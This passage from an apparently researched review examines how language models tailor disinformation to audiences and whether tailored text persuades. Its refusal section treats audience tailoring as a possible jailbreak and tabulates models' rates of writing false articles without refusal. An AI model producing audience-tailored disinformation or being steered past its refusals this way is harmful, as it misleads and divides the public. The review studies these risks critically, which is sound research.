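Describing the group in detail raised the scores. Articles for European conservatives scored highest and those for students and urban residents scored lowest, on both health and politics, possibly because conservatives share values that a text can appeal to, while urban residents may have little in common beyond where they live. Zugecova and colleagues also tried five narrower profiles, such as an elderly conservative interested in farming. These articles scored slightly higher than those based on a group's name alone, but Gemma was the only judge, and the researchers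 had paired each profile with a claim that suited it.

An article scores 0 if it ignores the group and 1 if it mentions the group but not its concerns. It scores 2 if the tailoring is forced or illogical, as in an article for city dwellers that warned ambulances might be slow to reach high-rise flats. To score 3, it must appeal to the group's values or worries in a way that fits naturally into the text, such as by having an invented nutrition expert talk about children's health in an article for parents.

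These scores mostly reflect the articles' arguments and values. All the articles were in the formal style of news, so a high score means that a model chose a worry parents might have, not that it wrote the way parents do. In the example of the library's notices, PerDisNews tests the row about the reading group and the last lecture much more than the one with the lower-case "heads up".

### How reliable the judges are

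To check the judges, five of the researchers rated 109 of the articles on the same scale. Their average score had a correlation of 0.76 with the three judges' average. That is much higher than GPT-4's 0.45 in the study by Vykopal and colleagues, although the question there was different. Averaging three judges' scores probably helped. The humans agreed less with each other, with an average correlation of 0.62, and all five gave the same score to only a third of the articles.

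The judges could tell whether an article addressed a group at all, but they were poor at separating good tailoring from clumsy tailoring. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 all count as "tailored", the judges' verdict matched the humans' for 92% of the articles. On the full scale, the rounded averages matched for only 56%. When a judge gave a 1 or a 2, often none of the five humans had given the same score.

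Even the 0.76 correlation may overstate how closely the judges would agree with humans on a random sample of articles. The team chose the 109 articles to spread GPT-4o's scores as evenly as possible, and included all 19 articles that GPT-4o had scored a 2. High scores are much more common in the full dataset, and a correlation is usually lower when the scores are less spread out.

The human raters had also read the group descriptions that the models received in the detailed requests. If a description is wrong about rural people, a rater can give a high score to an article that few rural people would find appealing. Zugecova and colleagues considered asking members of the target groups to rate the articles, but decided against it because showing people disinformation written for them raised an ethical problem. The scores therefore measure how well an article fits the raters' idea of its audience.

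### One hundred and fifty invented readers

Leite and colleagues asked eight models to tailor 324 false narratives to 150 reader profiles. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2), and five were open-weight models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. The profiles combined six countries, five generations and five political orientations, from far left to far right. The reader's country determined whether the article was in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi. The models produced nearly 1.6 million texts, and those from the three commercial models cost about $2,900.

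Qwen 2.5, one of the eight models, judged whether each text reflected the reader's country, generation and politics. The average across the three traits was 91% for Grok, 85% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude. The open-weight models ranged from 61% for Qwen itself down to 41% for Vicuna. Country was the easiest trait to reflect, and generation was usually the hardest. Mistral-Nemo's texts reflected the reader's country 93% of the time but their generation only 30%. A model can indicate a country by naming a city, but few words are clearly specific to people born between 1965 and 1980.

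Qwen was not a very accurate judge. Its F1 averaged 0.68 on texts that people had labelled, where guessing would give about 0.5. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses tailored texts or wrongly labels others as tailored. Leite and colleagues describe Qwen's reliability as near-human, but that is a modest standard here because people agreed so little with each other. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For tailoring, kappa ranged from 0.10 in Hindi to 0.48 in Portuguese. It was slightly below zero on whether a Hindi text suited its reader's generation.

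Qwen's scores may also be too high. In the sample that people labelled, they finally judged 120 of 270 articles (44%) to be tailored, whereas Qwen's scores for the eight models average 62%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the human figure counts one verdict per article and Qwen's scores combine three traits. Still, the order of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages, at least where the gaps are as wide as the one between Grok and Vicuna.

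### What changes in the wording

AI-TRAITS provides more evidence about style than PerDisNews does. Leite and colleagues used a classifier to count persuasion techniques, which are rhetorical devices that push a reader towards a view. Tailored texts contained 4.28 different techniques on average, 42% more than the 3.01 in untailored texts. They also named more people, places and organisations (2.05 per text, compared with 1.51), with place names increasing the most.

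The team also analysed the English texts with LIWC's word lists. Tailored articles contained more words about belonging, such as "we" and "community", and more absolute words, such as "always" and "never". Articles for baby boomers, then aged 61 to 79, contained many more words about memory and nostalgia than untailored articles, a difference of 1.02 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, the average article for boomers contained more of these words than about 85% of untailored articles. Articles for the two youngest generations contained more internet slang, such as "lol" and "omg".

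The models used more place names and words for ethnic groups because the tailoring request included instructions to mention nationalities and to use regional, social and cultural references. They might use fewer of these words if they received only a description of the reader. The request did not mention nostalgia or slang, so the models chose to add those themselves.

However, the way the team selected texts probably exaggerated all the differences. They compared the untailored articles with only those tailored articles that Qwen had classified as tailored. If Qwen treats nostalgia as a sign that an article is meant for older readers, for example, articles without it drop out of the comparison, and those that remain are bound to be more nostalgic. The selection was severe, since Qwen detected signs of the reader's generation in only 15 to 30% of the open-weight models' texts.

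Keeping only the tailored articles that passed Qwen's test also changed the mix of models. Grok's texts passed more than twice as often as Vicuna's, so Grok had a larger share of the tailored texts than of the untailored ones. If Grok uses more rhetoric than Vicuna whatever the audience, the number of persuasion techniques would rise even if tailoring had no effect. It would be fairer to keep every tailored article and compare each model's tailored texts only with its own untailored ones.

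The results by country have a similar problem. Articles for Indian readers contained an average of 5.52 persuasion techniques and those for Brazilian readers 5.01, while the averages for the other four countries were all below four. Leite and colleagues compared every country with the average for untailored articles across all four languages, which was 3.01. The articles for India were in Hindi and those for Brazil in Portuguese, and no other country's articles were in either language. The models may use more persuasion techniques in Hindi for any reader, or the classifier may detect more of them in Hindi.

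A higher count doesn't make an article more convincing, either. Leite and colleagues did not show the articles to readers to test their effect.

### Stereotypes

For the PerDisNews dataset, Zugecova and colleagues asked several language models to list each group's characteristics and wrote descriptions based on the answers. For conservatives and liberals, they also used a politics textbook. In the descriptions, seniors are "physically frail" and respond well to nostalgia, while rural residents are "suspicious of outsiders". The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions are stereotypical. They left out religious groups and marginalised minorities for ethical reasons, so the dataset doesn't show how the models would write for groups that stereotypes harm more.

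AI-TRAITS gives the models only a few labels for each reader. A fifth of its profiles are readers from Generation Alpha, who were no older than 12 at the time, and each of these children has a political orientation. There is no body of writing by or for far-right British ten-year-olds that a model could have learned from, so it can only combine what it associates with "far right", "British" and "child". The slang in articles for young readers may also come from such associations. Neither team compared the articles with writing by the groups they were tailored to, so the slang shows what the models associate with young people rather than how young people write.

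Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, describe earlier work in which model-written personas relied too heavily on racial markers and culturally coded language. In their own experiments, they gave seven models different cues to a user's age, gender or ethnicity, then asked for advice, factual judgements or help with writing. When the user's message stated the group outright, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. When the models saw real conversations by members of the group instead, they did so in only 9.

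These experiments tested answers to a member of a group, not articles for a whole group, but they suggest that a model changes its text more in response to a label than to real evidence about people. PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS both used labels, so their results may overstate how much a model would adapt to samples of a group's own writing. The results are more realistic for someone who types in the name of an audience, but the extra tailoring may be caricature. Wen and colleagues' mixed results from naming Reddit communities also suggest this.

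### Ten languages and three platforms

Macko extended the PerDisNews method to ten languages: English, German, Hungarian, Estonian, Ukrainian and five other Slavic languages. The study used 16 open-weight models and the same six false claims. Each request was for a social media post on X, Telegram or Mastodon. Two thirds of the requests also named an audience, either European conservatives or urban residents, the groups with the best and the worst results in PerDisNews. Half the requests were for a post against the claim, to test whether models could also tailor corrections.

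Three models that had written none of the posts scored the tailoring from 0 to 3. The average across all ten languages was 0.82. English averaged highest at 1.52, followed by German at 0.99, and Estonian was lowest at 0.60. Every model tested did best in English. Mistral-Nemo, for example, scored 2.31 in English and 0.32 in Estonian.

Many of the low scores reflect more basic failures than poor tailoring. About a third of the posts in the eight languages other than English and German contained stray code, repetition or other noise, compared with 2% in English. About a quarter of the posts that should have been in Slovak were not. Macko notes that the judges may also work better in English. The best models had much less trouble. The two versions of Gemma 3 scored at least 1.7 in every language, so they tailored posts in Estonian better than the average model did in English.

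The models tailored posts to a platform somewhat more often than to a group. Among the posts with a named audience, 47% showed at least some tailoring to the platform and 37% to the group. The judges used a different scale for each, so the gap is only approximate. It is plausible, though, because a platform's usual length and format are easy to describe and follow, while addressing the worries of urban residents in Slovenia takes much more knowledge.

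When Macko asked models for tailored posts against a false claim, about as many posts supported the claim as opposed it, and several of the newest models tended to support it. Macko suspects that the request described the claim in a way that favoured it. A fact-checker using the same technique could therefore get well-tailored posts that argue for the wrong side.

### Does tailoring reduce refusals?

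Zugecova and colleagues conclude that tailoring works as a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. They report that the models refused 5.2% of requests without tailoring, 4.5% when the request named a group and 3.5% when it described the group in full.

These numbers appear to be shares of all 2,268 articles rather than of the 756 in each condition. The paper also reports that Gemma refused 66% of the time, Falcon 7%, Llama 5% and the other models no more than 1% each, for an average of 13.3%. The three numbers add up to 13.2%, which nearly matches that average. If they were rates within each condition, the overall rate would be their average, 4.4%. The refusal rates within each condition were therefore probably about 15.6% without tailoring, 13.5% with a name and 10.5% with a description.

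On this reading, the full description lowered refusals by about 5 percentage points. Leite and colleagues quote the earlier result as a change of 1.7 and present their own average of 4 points as an extension of it. The effect in PerDisNews was probably larger than that 4-point average, but in English, the only language PerDisNews covers, AI-TRAITS shows a bigger change of almost 8 points.

PerDisNews offers only weak evidence that tailoring lowers refusal rates. The difference in refusals between requests with no tailoring and those that name a group is about 16 articles out of 756, which could easily be chance. The difference between no tailoring and a full description of the group is less likely to be chance, but it comes mostly from one model, Gemma. Gemma refused 152 of its 252 tailored requests (60%) and, judging by its overall rate, about 77% of the untailored ones. The other models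 refused so rarely that tailoring could hardly lower their rates.

The table gives broader evidence from AI-TRAITS, showing the percentage of texts that each model produced without a refusal or a warning. It leaves out malformed texts, such as those that broke off or switched language, which made up 30% of Vicuna's tailored output and 25% of Qwen's.

| Model | Untailored | Tailored | Change in points |
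|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 98.0% | 98.8% | +0.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 89.6% | 93.7% | +4.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 86.6% | 93.8% | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% | +3.9 |
| Llama 3 | 76.1% | 74.7% | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 53.5% | 63.6% | +10.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% | +0.9 |
| All models | 78.2% | 82.2% | +4.0 |

The models mostly complied whether or not the request named an audience. About 78% of untailored requests with a usable answer led to a false article without any warning, and tailoring raised that rate by four percentage points. It raised the rate a lot for Gemma, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen, barely changed it for Claude and Grok, and slightly lowered it for Llama. By language, the increase ranged from almost 8 points in English to 0.1 in Hindi. Tailoring therefore looks more like one of many changes in a request that can affect whether a model complies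 than like a general way around safeguards.

Several explanations are possible. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), a study of chatbots that store information about their users, suggests that a harmful request can seem more legitimate when it fits that information. Describing the intended reader may have a similar effect, since teachers and advertisers routinely adapt text to an audience. The added instructions may also shift the model's attention from the false claim to the writing task.

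The drop in refusals could be due to the length of the request rather than its description of an audience. Zugecova and colleagues name prompt length as a possible confound and do not claim that tailoring caused the drop. In their experiment, the longest request also had the most detail about the reader, so the results cannot separate the two effects. A simple test would be to add a passage of equal length on something unrelated to the reader, such as the article's layout, and see whether refusals fall just as much.

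The wording of a request matters a great deal. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to produce misleading arguments and found that refusal rates differed by only 11 percentage points between claims, but by up to nearly 100 points between ways of asking. AI-TRAITS used one wording for all its tailoring requests, and the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed with another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how small open models change their answers when a prompt assigns them a personal trait. It found that results from one wording predicted the answers to a reworded prompt less well than fresh measurements did.

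A model's willingness to write a false article can also depend on which country the article is about. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models for false articles about 195 countries. Llama 3.3 complied with 66% of the English requests about the United States and 83% of those about Eswatini, and compliance was generally higher for less developed countries. AI-TRAITS profiles specify the reader's country, not the country the claim is about, but a model that adapts a story for Indian readers may move the story to India. The model might then be more willing to write because of the new setting rather than the tailoring.

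Leite and colleagues also found that models refused most often when claims were about religion, health or crime, and least often when they were about justice or the economy. They report that politically charged names had a strong effect, with refusals in 54.8% of cases each for Zelensky, Adolf Hitler and Nazism. The identical figures suggest that all three names came from the same narrative. If so, the figures are evidence about that one claim rather than about the names.

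Refusals also differed by language, but not consistently across studies. In AI-TRAITS, nearly every model refused most often in Russian, and all of Grok's few refusals were in Russian. In Macko's study, which did not include Russian, 19% of the English posts contained a refusal, compared with 5% of the Hungarian ones.

### Newer models

All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models haven't always refused more often. In Macko's results, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters refused 32% of requests, while its successor of the same size, Llama 3.3, refused 1%. The refusal rate also fell from 21% to 3% between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters. Half of these requests were for a text against the false claim, so some of the older models' refusals blocked corrections rather than disinformation.

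In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 more recent models in July 2026. They collected claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, removed those that a fact-check had found true, and asked the models for social media posts supporting the rest, which were false, misleading or impossible to verify. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated a claim or made it more harmful in 9% of its answers, Claude Opus 5 in 13%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 45%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 62% and Ministral 14B in 91%. Model size did not explain the differences. Opus 5 complied more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which did so about 3% of the time, though the figures for the newest models rest on only about a week of data.

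Low compliance does not always mean that a model has recognised a harmful claim. Quelle and colleagues also requested posts about harmless political claims and found that many of the safer models tended to avoid political posts altogether. Most of the Chinese models complied much less often when a claim was well founded but critical of China.

Refusals were much rarer in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents spread false beliefs to one another. Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly refused to write 13 of 540 false posts, Claude Opus 5 refused 3, and eight other models, including GPT-5.5, refused none. Opus 5's result differs from its result in the July test partly because Quelle and colleagues also gave a model credit when it wrote a post but removed the harmful part of the claim, while this experiment counted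 only outright refusals. The two experiments also used different claims.

Tailoring has received less attention. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey published in July 2026, treats misinformation written for particular audiences as a separate line of research, but cites only two studies when it introduces the subject. The two tests of newer models did not compare requests that named an audience with requests that did not, so they do not show whether tailoring still makes a model more likely to comply.

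## Why familiar language might persuade

Neither PerDisNews nor AI-TRAITS tested whether tailored articles change readers' minds. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why a message in familiar language might do so. Each explanation involves several steps from the message to the reader's belief, and can fail if one of them is weak. Some explanations begin with the message's style. Others begin with its arguments, which a writer can tailor to a reader in any style.

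### Accommodation and similarity

The social psychologist Howard Giles developed communication accommodation theory, which describes how people adjust their speech to one another. Speakers *converge* when they speak more like the listener, for example by picking up the listener's words, and *diverge* when they speak less like the listener. According to the theory, listeners warm to the speaker if they take convergence as a sign of respect or a wish to get along, and they may then be more open to the speaker's claims.

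The early steps of this chain have better support than the last one. McMahon (2026), in *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, describes a 2003 study in which waitresses got higher tips when they repeated customers' orders exactly than when they paraphrased them. A tip shows goodwill, but the customers had no claim to accept or reject. A 1993 study by Aune and Kikuchi, which McMahon also cites, comes closer to testing persuasion. It found that people agreed more with a persuasive message when its language was more like their own. But this is a correlation, and people may have felt that a message sounded like them because they already shared its opinion. People from the same background also tend to share opinions and ways of speaking, so the two could go together even if neither affects the other.

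Accommodation theory fits a conversation better than a published post. Someone who reads a post in the style of a farmer will probably think that the writer is a farmer, not that the writer has adjusted to farmers. The relevant idea is then the *similarity principle*, which Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, describe as a long-standing finding that people are more easily persuaded by those they see as similar to themselves. The style suggests that the writer belongs to the reader's group, so the reader assumes that the writer shares their interests and knows their circumstances, and trusts the claim more as a result.

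Experiments with chatbots cast doubt on the idea that trust leads to belief. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people debated with AI models that seemed to come from their own country or a foreign one. They reported less human-like trust in the foreign model, but it was no less persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality during conversations about giving to charity affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. Trust therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a chatbot to persuade people. It may matter more when readers think the writer is a neighbour.

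### Ease of reading and personal relevance

Familiar wording is also easy to read, and psychologists call this ease *fluency*. Readers may mistake it for a sign that they have seen the claim before, and a claim that seems familiar is easier to believe. This can happen without their thinking about the writer. Fluency gives little reason to imitate a group, though, because almost everyone finds plain wording easy to read. Imitation would increase fluency only if the group found its own vocabulary easier than standard language.

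Difficult wording can have advantages too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggests that the models' more sophisticated language may have signalled expertise, although complexity did not fully explain why they were more persuasive than people. In preregistered experiments, Shin (2023) found support for the idea that editing a message with a language model improves many of its features at once, making it more persuasive to readers with different tastes in language. If so, one well-edited version could work for several groups, and a propagandist would gain less from writing a separate version for each.

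Personal relevance affects persuasion through attention. A message that mentions the reader's situation may get a closer reading, and someone who thinks harder about an argument is more likely to accept it if it is good and, by the same logic, to see what is wrong with it if it is bad. This matters for disinformation because the best arguments for a false claim are often weak.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from health leaflets, not disinformation. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cite a review of 57 studies in which printed health materials were better at changing what people did when tailored to their demographics, behaviour and psychology. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested AI-written requests for donations, readers rated personalised requests as no more persuasive than generic ones. When a language model had personalised the request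 wrongly, they rated it 0.34 standard deviations below the generic version. These results suggest that a writer who guesses at readers' circumstances could lose more from a wrong guess than they would gain from a right one. However, the ratings measure how persuasive the appeals seemed, not how many people they persuaded.

### Arguments that fit the reader's values

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, define *moral reframing* as arguing for a position that an audience usually opposes by appealing to that audience's own moral concerns. Kodapanakkal, in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitude*, gives an example from earlier work by Feinberg and Willer, in which an argument for same-sex marriage aimed at American conservatives describes same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans". The argument brings to mind a value that readers already hold,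 and the position seems to follow from it. Readers can change their minds about marriage without giving up their beliefs about patriotism.

People often fail to argue this way. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, describe a "moral empathy gap" between liberals and conservatives, in which their different moral concerns undermine communication. A language model could help a writer by suggesting arguments that someone with the writer's values would not think of.

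According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral and economic arguments about new technologies persuaded people about equally well, but that moral arguments could also make them more resistant to compromise. This side effect of reframing would suit propagandists engaged in what CSET called "wedging", which aims to deepen divisions.

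The largest body of evidence on fitting arguments to readers is a meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022). *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* pooled the results of 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. All the experiments matched messages to people's motivations, such as their goals, needs and values. For example, a matched appeal for volunteers would stress networking to people who want to build relationships and the benefits to society to people with altruistic goals.

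Matching had an average positive effect on persuasion of r = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who got a matched message was more persuaded than about 66% of those who got the comparison message, where no effect would give 50%. In earlier reviews, other kinds of matching, such as tailoring to age or to beliefs about risk, usually had average effects below r = 0.10, or less than about 58% on the same comparison.

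The figure of 0.20 probably overstates what a propagandist could gain. The effect was larger when the comparison message conflicted with people's motivations, such as a message about networking shown to an altruist. In such experiments, part of the difference arises because the mismatched message reduces persuasion. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) separated the effects of matching and mismatching in experiments with American adults and showed that mismatched messages can have this effect. With political values, a mismatch reduced persuasion more than a match increased it. A propagandist who would otherwise send everyone the same neutral message can expect only the benefit of a match, and risks reducing persuasion if they misjudge the audience.

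The effect was also larger when experimenters created a motivation than when they measured an existing one. Someone writing for a group of strangers can do neither and has to infer their motives from a label such as "rural residents". The 702 experiments matched messages to motives, so they don't directly support the idea that imitating a group's style persuades.

### Winning and losing arguments on Reddit

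Evidence about wording comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) paired each reply that earned a delta with the losing reply from the same discussion whose vocabulary was most similar. They compared the words in each reply with the words in the original post, using 3,456 pairs.

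Winning replies shared proportionally fewer *content words* with the post, which carry the subject matter, such as "speed" or "insurance". They shared more function words, such as "the" and "of", which language style matching also counts. This looks like good evidence for accommodation, because the successful challengers seem to have brought new material while writing in the poster's style.

But the function-word result depends on length. Winning replies were usually longer, and a longer reply has more chances to share function words with the post. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the winners shared fewer function words with the post than the losers did. The result for content words stayed the same. As the researchers point out, cutting a reply also removes part of its argument, so the reversal does not prove that the original pattern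 was false. It does make the pattern weak evidence that matching someone's style persuades them.

A program that used only these measures of overlap picked the winner in 65.1% of new pairs, compared with 59.6% for one that used only the words of the replies. The most useful clue was how much a reply's wording differed from the post's. The study's evidence on ease of reading is harder to use because the text describes the winners' full set of replies as more complex, while the results table appears to give them a lower reading grade, which would make them simpler.

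Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused people to change their minds. Someone who understands the poster's position well might both argue better and write more like the poster, with the similar style only a by-product. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, so they may have been more willing to consider them than people who come across a political post by chance.

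### When imitation backfires

Listeners do not always welcome convergence. Some younger adults address older people in *elderspeak*, which uses simple sentences, endearments and "we" in place of "you". It may help some listeners, but many people consider it patronising. A model given a description of seniors as "physically frail", as in PerDisNews, could easily write in the same patronising way.

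In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested how two groups respond when an AI uses their own way of speaking. The 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who use queer slang watched short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a suggestion from an AI or answer on their own. One AI used standard American English and the other used the participant's own variety. GPT-4 translated the phrases, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five raters recognised as the intended variety.

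The speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions from the AI that used standard English, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more and found it less frustrating. The users of queer slang felt more personally connected to the AI that used their slang, but they did not rely on it more and found it more frustrating. These results include only participants who noticed the intended variety, so they don't cover cases where the imitation was too weak to notice.

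Some participants enjoyed the imitation, and one said the answers "felt more like me talking". Others called it forced, unnatural or mocking. One remarked that even people who use LGBTQ slang don't use it constantly. An imitation made up entirely of authentic phrases can still be a caricature if it uses too many of them.

Part of this reaction was to the speaker being an AI rather than to the style. One participant disliked the idea of an AI using African American English, especially if the programmer wasn't Black, and others felt that an AI should use standard English. A propagandist who hides the use of a model would avoid that objection, unless the style revealed the deception. The study also measured whether people accepted hints about a video, which is very different from changing their opinions.

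Imitation can fail even when it involves no slang. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. For half of them, a program analysed the function words in the person's latest messages before each reply and told the chatbot how to adjust its tone. For the other half, the chatbot kept to one friendly, moderately formal style. People found the fixed style more satisfying and more personal, and even rated it as better adapted to them (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the adjusted style).

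Brandt and Wang suggest that the adjustments made the chatbot seem inconsistent, and they compare this to *over-accommodation*, when a speaker adapts more than the listener wants. Their experiment is limited evidence about close imitation, because the two chatbots matched their users' function words equally well on average. Their explanation also applies less to a single post, which has no earlier turns to be inconsistent with, than to an account with a long history.

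People sometimes like an AI that talks the way they do. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from AI, ten participants liked it when the AI adopted styles or names that suited them, such as "mate". Unlike readers of a propagandist's post, these participants chose to talk to the AI and could tell it how to speak.

### Experiments that change only the style

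To show that imitation itself persuades, an experiment must change a text's style while keeping its argument the same. Few experiments have done this with AI-written text, and the closest ones from 2025 and 2026 found no reliable effect on people's opinions or choices.

Rahman and colleagues came closest to isolating style. They had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, using the same evidence and order of argument for everyone. For half the participants, it adapted its style to their personality, so an extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis. The other half got plain statements in a flat tone. Independently of the style they got, half the participants received arguments connected to their own lives and values, such as their job,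 age or income.

Participants noticed both kinds of adaptation, but only the personal arguments reliably affected their rankings. These arguments raised the share of participants who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. Participants who got them did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct, which is further evidence that arguments can persuade without increasing trust. The result suggests that relevance and values matter more than style, but it can't separate the effects of relevance and values because the personal arguments drew on both.

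The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of style. Suppose matching someone's style has an effect of r = 0.10, around the upper end of what ordinary tailoring achieves. A simple comparison of two groups of 120 people would detect it only about a third of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 people per group. Rahman and colleagues matched the AI's style to participants' results on a personality questionnaire, so they didn't test imitation of the participants' own writing.

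McMahon tested this kind of imitation. Participants had three short debates with an AI that tried to match their way of writing and three with one that tried to write differently. They reported more trust in the AI that matched them, but the one that wrote differently shifted their opinions more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI also composed its arguments during each debate, so they could have differed in quality as well as style.

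Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 4,955 Americans, but combined style with content. They asked GPT-4 to write political messages using the language and beliefs of the Democratic or Republican party, without naming the party. Overall, messages that imitated the reader's own party were no more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary messages. On a 100-point scale, they were just over one point more persuasive when they argued for a position and just over one point less persuasive when they argued against one.

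One exception was the false narrative that US elections are rigged. Messages arguing this moved opinions 4.26 points more when they imitated the reader's own party than when they imitated the other party. Their advantage over GPT-4's ordinary messages was only 2.55 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This fits the finding that mismatched language reduces persuasion more than matched language increases it. The imitation may also have been poor, since participants correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

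None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for disinformation, where a reader believes a post was written by someone from their own community. Participants in the stock and debate experiments knew they were talking to an AI, so they had no reason to see it as a member of their community. In the party experiment, most of the imitations did not make the writer's supposed allegiance clear. The similarity principle could still hold for a convincing imitation that appears to have a human author, but the evidence for it so far comes from research on people who were alike or seemed to be, not from tests of machine-written style.

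## What experiments with AI-written messages found

Most trials of tailored AI messages let the model change both the arguments and the style. A propagandist would probably do the same, telling a model about the readers and using whatever it writes. In the most informative trials, researchers randomly assign people to a tailored message, an untailored one or none, then ask them to rate their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. A one-point effect means that average agreement was one point higher than in the comparison group.

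### Matching personality and values

The first results favoured tailoring. In 2024 Matz and colleagues reported a series of studies in which ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 wrote ads and appeals to suit a reader's personality, politics or moral values. According to a summary by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues in *Tailored to you* (2026), people found the tailored messages more persuasive and said they would pay or donate more after reading them.

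Most of those studies compared a message that fitted the reader with one for a different kind of reader. The last study instead compared tailored ads with generic ones, in 297 people whose personality scores the team already had. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.31 standard deviations higher than people who first saw a generic ad rated theirs (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.53), and they offered to pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, the difference in ratings was only 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

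*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political ads matched to readers' *openness to experience*, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty and self-examination. The participants were British adults, 440 in one study and about 800 in each of the other three, and each rated how persuasive ten ads were. The first two studies used real ads from Facebook. For the last two, GPT-3 and ChatGPT respectively rewrote real ads in two versions, one for very open readers and one for less open readers.

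Readers rated an ad lower the more its openness differed from their own. For each standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 for the real ads, 0.03 for ChatGPT's ads (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.04) and 0.01 for GPT-3's, which was not quite statistically significant. The models' deliberate tailoring therefore had less than half the effect of the differences already present among the real ads.

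Simchon and colleagues did not test whether the ads changed anyone's opinion. They cite a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so the ratings explained less than 20% of the variation in them. Participants in the two AI studies also never saw a neutral version of an ad, so the results compare ads that fit the reader well with ads that fit poorly.

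### Tailoring to demographics

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions in an experiment with 8,587 American adults, who first gave details such as their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some people got a message based on one to nine of their own details, and others got one based on details that were wrong for them. A third group got a message written without any information about the reader, and a control group read nothing.

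Compared with the control group, the untailored message raised agreement by 6.20 points, the tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The 1.37-point gap between the untailored and tailored messages was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from tailoring being about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, tailored messages did significantly worse than untailored ones. Each extra detail given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

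Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a position may depend on the issue and little on the reader. GPT-4 may also have been inaccurate about what particular groups believe, or it may have written stereotypical messages based on each group's most common view. The stereotypes in PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS make this last explanation plausible.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports two trials, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing opinion. A generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, and a six-turn exchange of arguments all shifted opinions by similar amounts, averaging about 2.5 to 4 points across the trials.

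Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise each text's main argument in one sentence. The summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped strongly, so tailoring had mostly changed how GPT-4 presented its arguments. This may be why tailoring added so little. The best evidence for matching comes from the meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues and concerns arguments that fit the reader's motives, but GPT-4 seems to have used much the same arguments for everyone.

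### Debates with GPT-4

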